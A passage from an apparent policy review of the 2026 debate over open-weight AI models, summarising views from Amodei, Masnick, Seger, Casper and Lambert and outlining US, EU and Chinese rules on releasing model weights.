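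In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, replied that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His main fear is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States has, and he thinks this danger is the same whether or not they publish the weights. Anthropic instead wants to keep powerful chips from such governments, stop large-scale efforts to copy models by training on their answers, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Amodei doubts that wide access would favour defenders in biology, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

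Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, was unconvinced, and his full headline accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. A testing requirement is not itself a ban, but it could act as one, depending on what a model must do to pass. No published safeguard reliably survives determined tampering, so if testers had to assume that attackers would tamper with the weights, the rule could stop open releases above a certain capability while closed models stayed on sale. Anthropic would benefit commercially from such a rule, which is a reason to have someone else set the test, but the rule could still be right for biology.

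According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an October article on the dispute in MIT Technology Review, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they help prevent a mass concentration of power, and would treat the technology as a public good. But Toh and Jain cite earlier work in which Seger and her co-authors recommended against unrestricted release of the most capable models and proposed staged release and gated access instead. Many of the experts in the magazine's article also favour staged release.

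Casper calls powerful open-weight models "wonderful, terrible and inevitable" in the title of his talk. If more releases are inevitable, research on durable safeguards is useful whatever anyone thinks of a particular release. Much of Casper's work is on such safeguards. Seger and Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the list of open problems with him, so people with different emphases can agree on what research is missing.

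Some defenders of open release would put the burden of proof on regulators. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* recommends weighing proven risks against benefits, permitting powerful open models by default and restricting them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. This standard makes more sense for products that a regulator can recall than for open weights, because the proof of risk may come from copies that no one can recall. But the opposite rule would also do harm if regulators blocked many harmless models to stop one dangerous one.

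*Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the *Journal of Democracy* in December, presents open models as essential to activists who oppose authoritarian governments. These activists have good reason to want a model that no company can monitor or withdraw, but it is less clear whether they need the most capable one. Much alignment research may not need the most capable model either.

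Nathan Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos had leaked in April. He revisited that argument at the end of October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), after weeks in which serious vulnerability disclosures surged and reports of hacks increased. He largely stood by it, though nervously, and conceded that "fine" might undersell the expensive, turbulent period ahead. He also described an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from any Firefox user who visited it. Finding the flaw is only one step in an attack, since a criminal would still have to plant such a site and attract visitors. The surge in disclosures is weak evidence against open weights in particular, because defenders and users of closed models find flaws too.

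### What the rules say

The US federal government has so far largely let developers decide whether to release model weights. According to Toh and Jain, a 2024 government review concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that officials build the capacity to monitor the risks and act on them. Mozilla reports that the federal government debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose how they govern and reduce risks.

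President Trump signed an executive order in 2026 with a 30-day review period. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes the policy commentators Dave Kasten, who called the period a "reasonable compromise", and Dean Ball, who thought the order was a mistake. The timing of any government review matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer can still change a closed model if officials find a problem after launch.

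The European Union's AI Act imposes documentation and transparency duties on developers of general-purpose models but partly exempts open ones. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The accompanying voluntary code of practice advises the same core safety measures for open and closed models. Because developers can hardly monitor open weights after release, the code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to companies that build on a model.

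China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI services also apply to both kinds of model. Özcan and colleagues found in a July 2025 review that the measures dealt mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour.

Zhang finds that governments have mostly required companies to be transparent about weapons and hacking risks, without prescribing particular protections. Official bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised that restricting the publication of frontier weights is one of the strongest safeguards available, but neither country has a clear procedure for deciding when to do so.
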